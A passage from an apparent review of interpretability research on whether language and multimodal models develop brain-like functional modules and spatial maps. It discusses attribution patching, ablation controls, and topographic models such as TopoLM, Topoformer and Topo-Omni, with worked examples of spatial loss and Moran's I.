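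The rest probably comes from neurons that matter for many tasks. All the scores come from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, so some of these neurons may help produce any kind of answer. The MLP layers that Hanna and colleagues found in every circuit are further evidence for this.

### GPT-2 and the problem of shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. A model could therefore group the tasks by topic without having separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning.

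Han and colleagues first addressed this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It answered both versions of a prompt correctly for 77% of the language pairs but for only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning pairs because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. When the researchers left out the language tasks, the difference between the remaining domains was only borderline significant.

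The absence of the four modules in GPT-2 shows that the tasks and the method don't automatically produce them. It is weaker evidence about the role of vocabulary, because a model that gives the same answer to "won" and "lost" has hardly any difference for attribution patching to trace, and its scores may be mostly noise. GPT-2 could therefore represent the topics well and still not show the modules.

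The direct controls are more informative. Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts of different tasks are, using four methods, and clustered the tasks by those similarities instead:

| Basis for the clusters | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Average word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
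| The model's own input vectors | 0.04 |

Vocabulary and meaning therefore recover part of the grouping, but much less than the neurons do. The researchers also used prompt similarity and domain together to predict how many neurons two tasks share. Domain still helped predict the overlap after they accounted for any of the four similarity measures. Its coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, which suggests that a good part of the effect comes from what the prompts are about.

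A shared prompt format could also raise the overlap among physical tasks and between physical and social ones. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and three social tasks use a similar one. The similarity measures would pick up only some of this.

### Why the studies disagree

The five studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

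| Study | Units | How they chose them | Main form of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | residual-stream coordinates | sentences against non-words, and two other contrasts | zero |
| Jamaa and colleagues | residual-stream coordinates | hard against easy sums, beliefs against photographs | zero |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | residual-stream coordinates | grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | zero |
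| Hanna and colleagues | mainly connections between components | estimated effect on the answer | value from another prompt |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | estimated effect on the answer | value from another prompt |

Model size is unlikely to be the main reason, because Jamaa and colleagues studied four of the same models as Han and colleagues: Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and two Qwen2.5 models. The localizers failed to separate mathematics from theory of mind in a group of models that included these four, while attribution patching separated formal from social reasoning in each of the four.

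The choice of unit probably matters more. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so setting one coordinate to zero erases everything the earlier layers added there, while removing an MLP neuron erases only that neuron's contribution. The stream's axes are also partly arbitrary, so there is less reason to expect one coordinate to serve one ability.

The methods also use different criteria to select units. A localizer selects units whose activations differ between two conditions, whether or not the model uses the difference. Attribution patching also requires the model's answer to depend on that difference. A localizer for mathematics might select a neuron that responds to the length of the numbers in a sum, but attribution patching would give that neuron a score close to zero if the two sums being compared had numbers of equal length.

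This strength of attribution patching comes with a limitation. To answer a question about Ali's feelings, a model has to read English whether the prompt says "won" or "lost". Neurons that process grammar have much the same activation on both prompts, so they score close to zero, and replacing their activations with those from the other prompt changes very little. The design therefore partly accounts for the low overlap between language and reasoning, and for the drop of only 0.5 points when Han and colleagues replaced the language neurons' activations in reasoning tasks.

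Other forms of ablation help to check this, because setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution even if that contribution is the same on both prompts. When Han and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language task in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by only 0.7 points on tasks from other domains, so the selectivity is real in that model. But the effects were much smaller than with replaced activations, which push the model towards the wrong answer. For formal reasoning, accuracy within the domain fell by 32.9 points with replacement and 6.2 points with zeroing.

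In another test on this model, they zeroed a wider set of neurons, the top 5% for a whole domain, and asked the model how heat changes a rubber band. It made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right without the language neurons, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions without the physical-reasoning neurons. This is only one example, but it is much closer to the pattern in aphasia than the total breakdown that AlKhamissi and colleagues reported.

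The findings of Han and colleagues may conflict less with those of Hanna and colleagues than they appear to. Both found more overlap between similar tasks. In Hanna and colleagues' circuits, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks that involve keeping track of a situation had an average overlap of 0.27. Hanna and colleagues also needed larger parts of the model to preserve 85% of its performance. When they selected whole attention heads and MLP layers, the average circuit contained about a quarter of them. Han and colleagues' figures show that the domains become harder to separate as the lists get longer. A model can contain both a few highly specialised neurons and many shared components, and each study emphasises one of these.

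Both groups also chose their categories in advance. Hanna and colleagues put arithmetic-like comparisons, facts and object tracking into one "functional" category, though these tasks may have little in common. Han and colleagues used four domains from neuroscience but acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner. The match with the brain therefore partly reflects the researchers' expectations about which network each task would use.

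### What "modular" means without location

Calling a brain modular usually implies that its modules are in particular places. A stroke can destroy the language regions and spare others because neighbouring tissue shares a blood supply. The modules that Han and colleagues describe have no such boundaries. The neurons for all four domains are mixed together in the same layers, and the overlaps don't depend on their order. (In models whose units do have fixed positions, the units that a localizer selects can form a region.)

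"Modular" here means that similar tasks depend on more of the same neurons than dissimilar tasks do, and that interfering with those neurons mainly affects similar tasks. Both properties can be measured without giving the neurons positions, but they are matters of degree and depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

This also differs from the modularity that Filan and colleagues measured, which concerns whether neurons connect more strongly within a group than outside it. Han and colleagues did not test the connections between the neurons they listed, so the neurons for arithmetic might connect mostly to one another or mostly to neurons on none of the lists.

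The lists also cover very little of the network. Each contains 0.1% of the neurons, so the lists for all 46 tasks include at most 4.6%, leaving at least 95% with no assigned domain. A map of the cortex that left out this much would look very incomplete, although many of the remaining neurons may contribute weakly to several domains.

Han and colleagues infer from the resemblance to the brain that modules can form without pressure to save energy. Separate groups of neurons might save energy in a brain, but a language model's training does not penalise the number of active neurons. They suggest that separate groups develop because they prevent different computations from interfering with one another, and compare this with wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats. The comparison is imperfect because language models learn from text that people wrote. If human writing already separates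 arithmetic from gossip, a model could pick up that division from its training data, and its modules would not have developed independently of the brain's.

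## Models trained to have a spatial layout

In a topographic model, every unit has a fixed place on a flat sheet, usually a grid, and training makes neighbouring units respond alike. Researchers can therefore check whether a module forms a patch on the sheet. They can't do this for the modules that Han and colleagues identified, because those neurons have no positions. Most topographic models come from neuroscientists who want to match the layout of the cortex as well as its responses. The models are also useful for interpretability, because researchers can train the same network with and without a layout and see what the layout changes.

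### Rewarding neighbours that respond alike

Training normally minimises a task loss, such as the error in predicting the next word. Many topographic models add a spatial loss:

$$L=L_{task}+\alpha L_{spatial},\qquad L_{spatial}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\text{corr}(r_{ij},d_{ij})\right)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activations of units i and j over many inputs, and $d_{ij}$ is their closeness on the sheet, for example 1/(1 + distance). The outer correlation is taken between $r_{ij}$ and $d_{ij}$ over all pairs of units. The spatial loss is 0 if this correlation is 1, and 1 if it is −1. The designers choose α, which sets how much the layout counts relative to the task.

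Suppose units A, B and C sit in a row. The activations of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, those of A and C 0.1, and those of B and C 0.2:

| Order in the row | Closeness of A and B | A and C | B and C | Match with similarity | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.99 | 0.997 |
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.202 |

Swapping B and C puts the two similar units side by side and lowers the spatial loss from 0.997 to 0.202. The task loss stays the same, because reordering units together with their weights never changes a network's output. The order therefore affects the training objective only through the spatial loss. In practice the units' positions are fixed, and training lowers the spatial loss by changing their weights until neighbouring units respond similarly.

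A sheet of 784 units has about 307,000 pairs, so to save time, researchers usually calculate the loss only within small neighbourhoods picked at random at each step. This rewards local order but doesn't determine where on the sheet a cluster forms.

### Measuring clusters with Moran's I

Moran's I measures how similar neighbouring values on a map are:

$$I=\frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

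N is the number of units and $x_i$ is the value at unit i, such as how much more strongly it responds to verbs than to nouns. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. A result near 1 means strong clustering, a result near 0 means no spatial pattern, and a negative result means that neighbours tend to differ.

An example grid has two rows of four units, each with a value of 1 if it prefers verbs or −1 if it prefers nouns. Counting diagonals, the grid has 16 pairs of neighbours. If both rows are 1, 1, −1, −1, the values match in 12 pairs and differ in four, so Moran's I = (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. If the two middle units in the top row are swapped, that row becomes 1, −1, 1, −1. Eight pairs now match and eight differ, so I = 0, even though the grid contains the same units.

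Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, so researchers often blur a model's activations before comparing them with a scan. Blurring raises the model's score by making neighbouring units more alike in any layout, so a blurred map needs to be compared with an equally blurred control.

### A loss or local connections

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the spatial loss to a language model similar to GPT-2 small. They arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28×28 grid and trained a second model without the spatial loss. When they played both models the verbs and nouns from a brain-imaging study, TopoLM developed patches for each and the control did not:

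| Measure | TopoLM | Without the spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moran's I for verbs against nouns | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| The same after blurring | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Prediction of brain activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The brain scans had a Moran's I of 0.96. Blurring brings TopoLM fairly close to this value, but it also raises the control from 0.11 to 0.60, even though the control learned no layout. The unblurred values therefore show the effect of the spatial loss more clearly.

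TopoLM also reproduced a finer detail from one brain study, which had found separate responses to verbs and nouns only for concrete words, such as "knit" and "goose". In TopoLM, Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the control stayed at about 0.11 for both. The language localizer also picked out several clusters in TopoLM, but these did not fully match the brain. Sentences produce a stronger response than unconnected words in the brain, but they did not in TopoLM. The control had the same mismatch, so the layout is probably not the cause.

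The layout modestly reduces performance on two measures. TopoLM scored five points lower than the control on BLiMP, and its loss on predicting the next word was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the control. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the gain on GLUE may come from the spatial loss reducing overfitting.

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024), in *Topoformer*, used no spatial loss and restricted the connections instead. An attention head normally compares one token's query q with another token's key k by adding up the products of their entries, such as $q_1k_1+q_2k_2+q_3k_3$. In a Topoformer, each key entry meets the sum of a local pool of query entries. With three entries in a row, this could give

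$$(q_1+q_2)k_1+(q_1+q_2+q_3)k_2+(q_2+q_3)k_3$$

Reordering the entries of q and k in the same way leaves the ordinary sum unchanged but generally changes this one, so the result now depends on each entry's position. Binhuraib and colleagues also replaced the matrix after the attention step with one in which each unit connects only to nearby units.

In a one-layer model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, pooling the queries lowered accuracy from 83% to 81%, and adding the local connections lowered it to 75%. The drop was smaller in a 16-layer Topoformer version of BERT, which averaged 75.3 on GLUE. A control that also had one attention head per layer scored 76.9, and a control with several heads per layer scored 78.1.

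The larger Topoformer developed clear patches for sentences about living or non-living things, for concrete or abstract sentences, and for sentences about sight or movement. Its patches for grammatical errors were much weaker. A simple classifier could distinguish these kinds of sentence about as well from the control model's activations as from the Topoformer's, so the control contained similar information without the patches.

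Rathi and colleagues also tested the Topoformer on verbs and nouns. Its Moran's I was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's 0.48, but only about 11% of its units responded significantly differently to the two. A map can be smooth even if most of the differences on it are noise, so they also calculated an "island" Moran's I, which uses only connected groups of significant units. TopoLM scored 0.52 on this measure and the Topoformer −0.51. The comparison doesn't show that a spatial loss is better than local connections, because the two models also differed in their training text and in how they processed it.

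### One sheet for vision, sound and language

TopoLM has a separate grid for every attention and MLP layer, so no cluster can extend from one layer to the next. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, June 2026) puts a whole network on one sheet. Its model, Topo-Omni, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes video, sound and text as input. The vision and audio encoders have 32 layers each, and a 36-layer language module combines their outputs.

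After each layer, a learned matrix converts the residual stream into activations on part of the sheet, and a reverse matrix converts them back for the next layer. For example, if two coordinates of the stream are 4 and 2, the sheet might hold their sum and difference, 6 and 2. The reverse step recovers 4 as half of 6 + 2, and 2 as half of 6 − 2. The units on the sheet are therefore new directions in the stream rather than its original coordinates. If the matrix is reversible, training can reorganise the sheet without changing what reaches the next layer, so the model can have a spatial layout with almost no loss in performance.

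AlKhamissi and colleagues placed Topo-Omni's vision and audio parts side by side and its language part above them. They trained the model on 4,364 videos with captions generated by the original Qwen model, so the task loss kept its behaviour close to the original's. They used no brain data or category labels in training.

They then applied localizers from brain imaging:

| Cluster | Contrast | Part of the model | Selectivity (d′) | Correlation with human responses |
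|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | faces against objects | vision | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Objects | objects against words | vision | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Scenes | scenes against objects | vision | 0.21 | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Written words | words against objects | vision | 0.19 | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Bodies | bodies against objects | vision | 0.21 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Speech | spoken non-words against garbled speech | audio | 0.19 | 0.69 |
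| Language | sentences against non-words | language | 1.39 | – |
| Multiple demand | arithmetic against stories | language | 0.54 | – |
| Theory of mind | false beliefs against outdated photographs | language | 0.15 | – |

The last column compares a cluster's average response to ten kinds of stimulus with that of the matching human region. The human data came from only six people.

Most of these clusters are less selective than the word "region" suggests. A d′ of 0.36 means the average response to faces is 0.36 standard deviations higher than the average response to everything else. If both sets of responses follow bell curves of the same width, a random face produces a stronger response than a random non-face only about 60% of the time. For the language cluster, the figure is about 84%.

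The statistical tests make the selectivity look more certain than it is. The test for faces gives a t-value of 27.4, but it treats 339 units as independent observations even though the spatial loss trains neighbouring units to respond alike.

Topo-Omni also developed smooth maps of a stimulus's position in the visual field and of a tone's pitch, in which neighbouring units tended to prefer neighbouring positions or pitches, as in the cortex. At a larger scale, the maps differed from those in the cortex. The visual map had no clear pinwheels, the rotating arrangements of preferred angles found in visual cortex, and the pitch map had no single gradient from low to high.

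### The same model without the spatial loss

In the most informative experiment with Topo-Omni, AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen model on the same videos with the spatial loss switched off. This control had selective groups of units similar in size and strength to Topo-Omni's, but the units were scattered across the sheet in a "salt-and-pepper" pattern.

| Measure | Topo-Omni | Without the spatial loss |
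|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of selective units | large, connected clusters | scattered |
| Average correlation with human response profiles | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Prediction of activity in a human face region (FFA-1) | 0.742 | 0.740 |
| OmniBench, overall | 43.78% | 43.70% |
| OmniBench, music | 52.83% | 53.77% |
| OmniBench, speech | 43.58% | 43.84% |
| OmniBench, sound events | 40.75% | 39.25% |

OmniBench tests whether a model can combine images, sounds and text, and none of the differences on it were statistically significant. Topo-Omni matched the human profiles better for faces, scenes and objects, and the control did so for words, bodies and speech. The correlations with human responses are lower than those in the previous table because this comparison used ranks. The two models predicted human brain activity equally well, within the margin of error, in 11 of 12 visual regions, and the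 control was better by 0.004 in the twelfth.

Topo-Omni and the control differed clearly only in how their units were arranged. Topo-Omni had a higher island Moran's I for every localizer. For human voices, its islands were about as clustered as those in brain scans, while the control's were much less clustered (t = −24.6). Judging by the degrees of freedom in these tests, the voice-selective units formed 79 islands in Topo-Omni and 418 in the control. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute most of the control's small islands to blurring.

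The control's units have no positions of their own, so the map places them on the sheet in the order the model happens to store them. Sorting them by their response to faces would produce a compact face region without changing any of the model's outputs. The scatter of face-responsive units in the control's map is therefore not evidence of how specialised the units are.

Sorting units by their response to faces might leave the scene- and word-selective units scattered, and training with the spatial loss has to produce one arrangement that works for all the units at once. A useful map doesn't require retraining the network, though. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* (2023) describes a map fitted to the representations of an already trained vision network. The map had face and scene regions, and a broader division between living things and objects.

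The clusters in Topo-Omni are weak evidence about ordinary networks, because the spatial loss created them. Topo-Omni and the ordinary model still both contain groups of units that respond more to faces, voices or sentences. A localizer can identify those units in either model, but they form a patch only in Topo-Omni.

### Driving and suppressing face units

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether the clusters affect the model's output. For each visual category, they subtracted the average activations on all the other categories from the average activations on that category. Adding this difference to the activations of the selected units pushes them towards the category ("driving"), and subtracting it pushes them away ("suppressing").

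Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced the model's accuracy at identifying faces to nearly zero but left its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely unchanged. Suppressing the units for those other categories hardly affected its accuracy on faces. Activating 15% of the face-selective units made the model identify nearly every stimulus as a face. Activating the body, scene or object units had a much weaker effect.

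This is good evidence that the selected units can control the model's answers about faces, but weaker evidence that face recognition normally depends on them to the same degree. Subtracting the face direction does more than setting a unit to zero, which would only remove the unit's contribution. A model that had only lost its information about faces could still guess among the four categories and be right about a quarter of the time, so an accuracy near zero suggests that the intervention pushed the model towards wrong answers.

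The experiments also can't show that the layout made a difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units by their selectivity, which can be measured without giving units a position, and they report these interventions only for Topo-Omni. They acknowledge that localizers allow similar ablations in models without a layout. To show that clustering matters, someone would need to repeat the experiment on the control, whose face-selective units are about as selective as Topo-Omni's.

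### What a layout adds

A spatial layout helps with experiments that target a location. An electrode or a magnetic pulse affects all the tissue around it, and a topographic model can imitate this by changing every unit within a certain radius. In the control, the same radius would contain an arbitrary mixture of units. Such simulations are useful to neuroscientists planning brain experiments, but interpretability researchers can already change any set of units they like.

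Maps are also easier to read than lists. Readers can see in one picture how many groups respond to a contrast and which other groups they overlap with, and can notice unexpected patches. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the sheet to search for new categories. They sorted short film segments by content, kept the categories that produced distinctive activity on the sheet, and looked for matching activity in scans of 83 people who had watched the same films. They reported two previously unknown networks in the human prefrontal cortex, one for animals and one for natural landscapes.

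These two discoveries need more evidence. All 135 animal segments came from one nature film, and all 105 landscape segments came from one film about mountain biking. The scans could therefore reflect anything distinctive about those films, such as their pace or soundtrack. The layout may not have been essential, since AlKhamissi and colleagues say a version of the model without it could also supply the contrasts.

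A spatial layout doesn't seem to make individual units easier to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained small image classifiers with a loss that penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average unit's selectivity for particular image categories was 0.234 without the loss and 0.236 with it. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

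The units that responded most strongly to a category had a larger effect on its score, relative to random units, in the topographic classifier than in the ordinary one. For each of 20 categories, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 most responsive units and copied their activations from an image of that category into an image of another. This changed the category's score 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units did in the ordinary classifier, and 2.79 times as much in the topographic one. The difference between the classifiers was highly significant when they counted every category in every model separately, but not when they compared the averages of the three training runs (p = 0.08).

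Compact clusters probably do not explain this result. The 16 units were on average 9.95 steps apart on the topographic sheet, compared with 10.60 in the ordinary classifier and 10.62 for units picked at random. They were only about 6% closer together than without the loss, and still spread over most of the sheet. The loss may have concentrated each category's influence in fewer units without gathering those units in one place.

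### Choices built into the sheet

Part of Topo-Omni's resemblance to the brain comes from its design. The vision encoder receives no sound and the audio encoder receives no images, so visual clusters can't form in the audio part, regardless of the spatial loss. The design also determines which parts of the sheet touch. The spatial loss shaped only the finer arrangement within and between these parts.

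The researchers also restricted the main analysis of visual clusters to the vision encoder after training, just as brain researchers restrict theirs to an anatomical area. Without this restriction, units selective for visual categories also appear in the language module. This is unsurprising, since the language module has to use the vision encoder's output, but it means that the clear division between the senses is partly a result of the restriction.

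The evidence is weakest for the language module. In the comparison with the control, no theory-of-mind units passed the p < 0.001 threshold used for the other localizers, so AlKhamissi and colleagues relaxed it to 0.05. The spatial loss also increased clustering much less in this module than in the encoders. The researchers think this is because the localizers used written text, while the sheet had been trained on video and sound. The multiple demand contrast selects units that respond more to arithmetic than to stories, so it would also select units that merely respond to numbers. The interventions covered only visual categories, so they offer no evidence that the language clusters affect the model's answers.

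The way positions are assigned and the training objective can also change the map. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the positions separately for each layer of TopoLM, so each layer had to develop its own map. In an equivalent model trained without shuffling, a single pattern of clusters repeated through the network. In *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, Sander and Hasson (2026) trained topographic image classifiers with two objectives and found that the layouts differed even though accuracy was similar.
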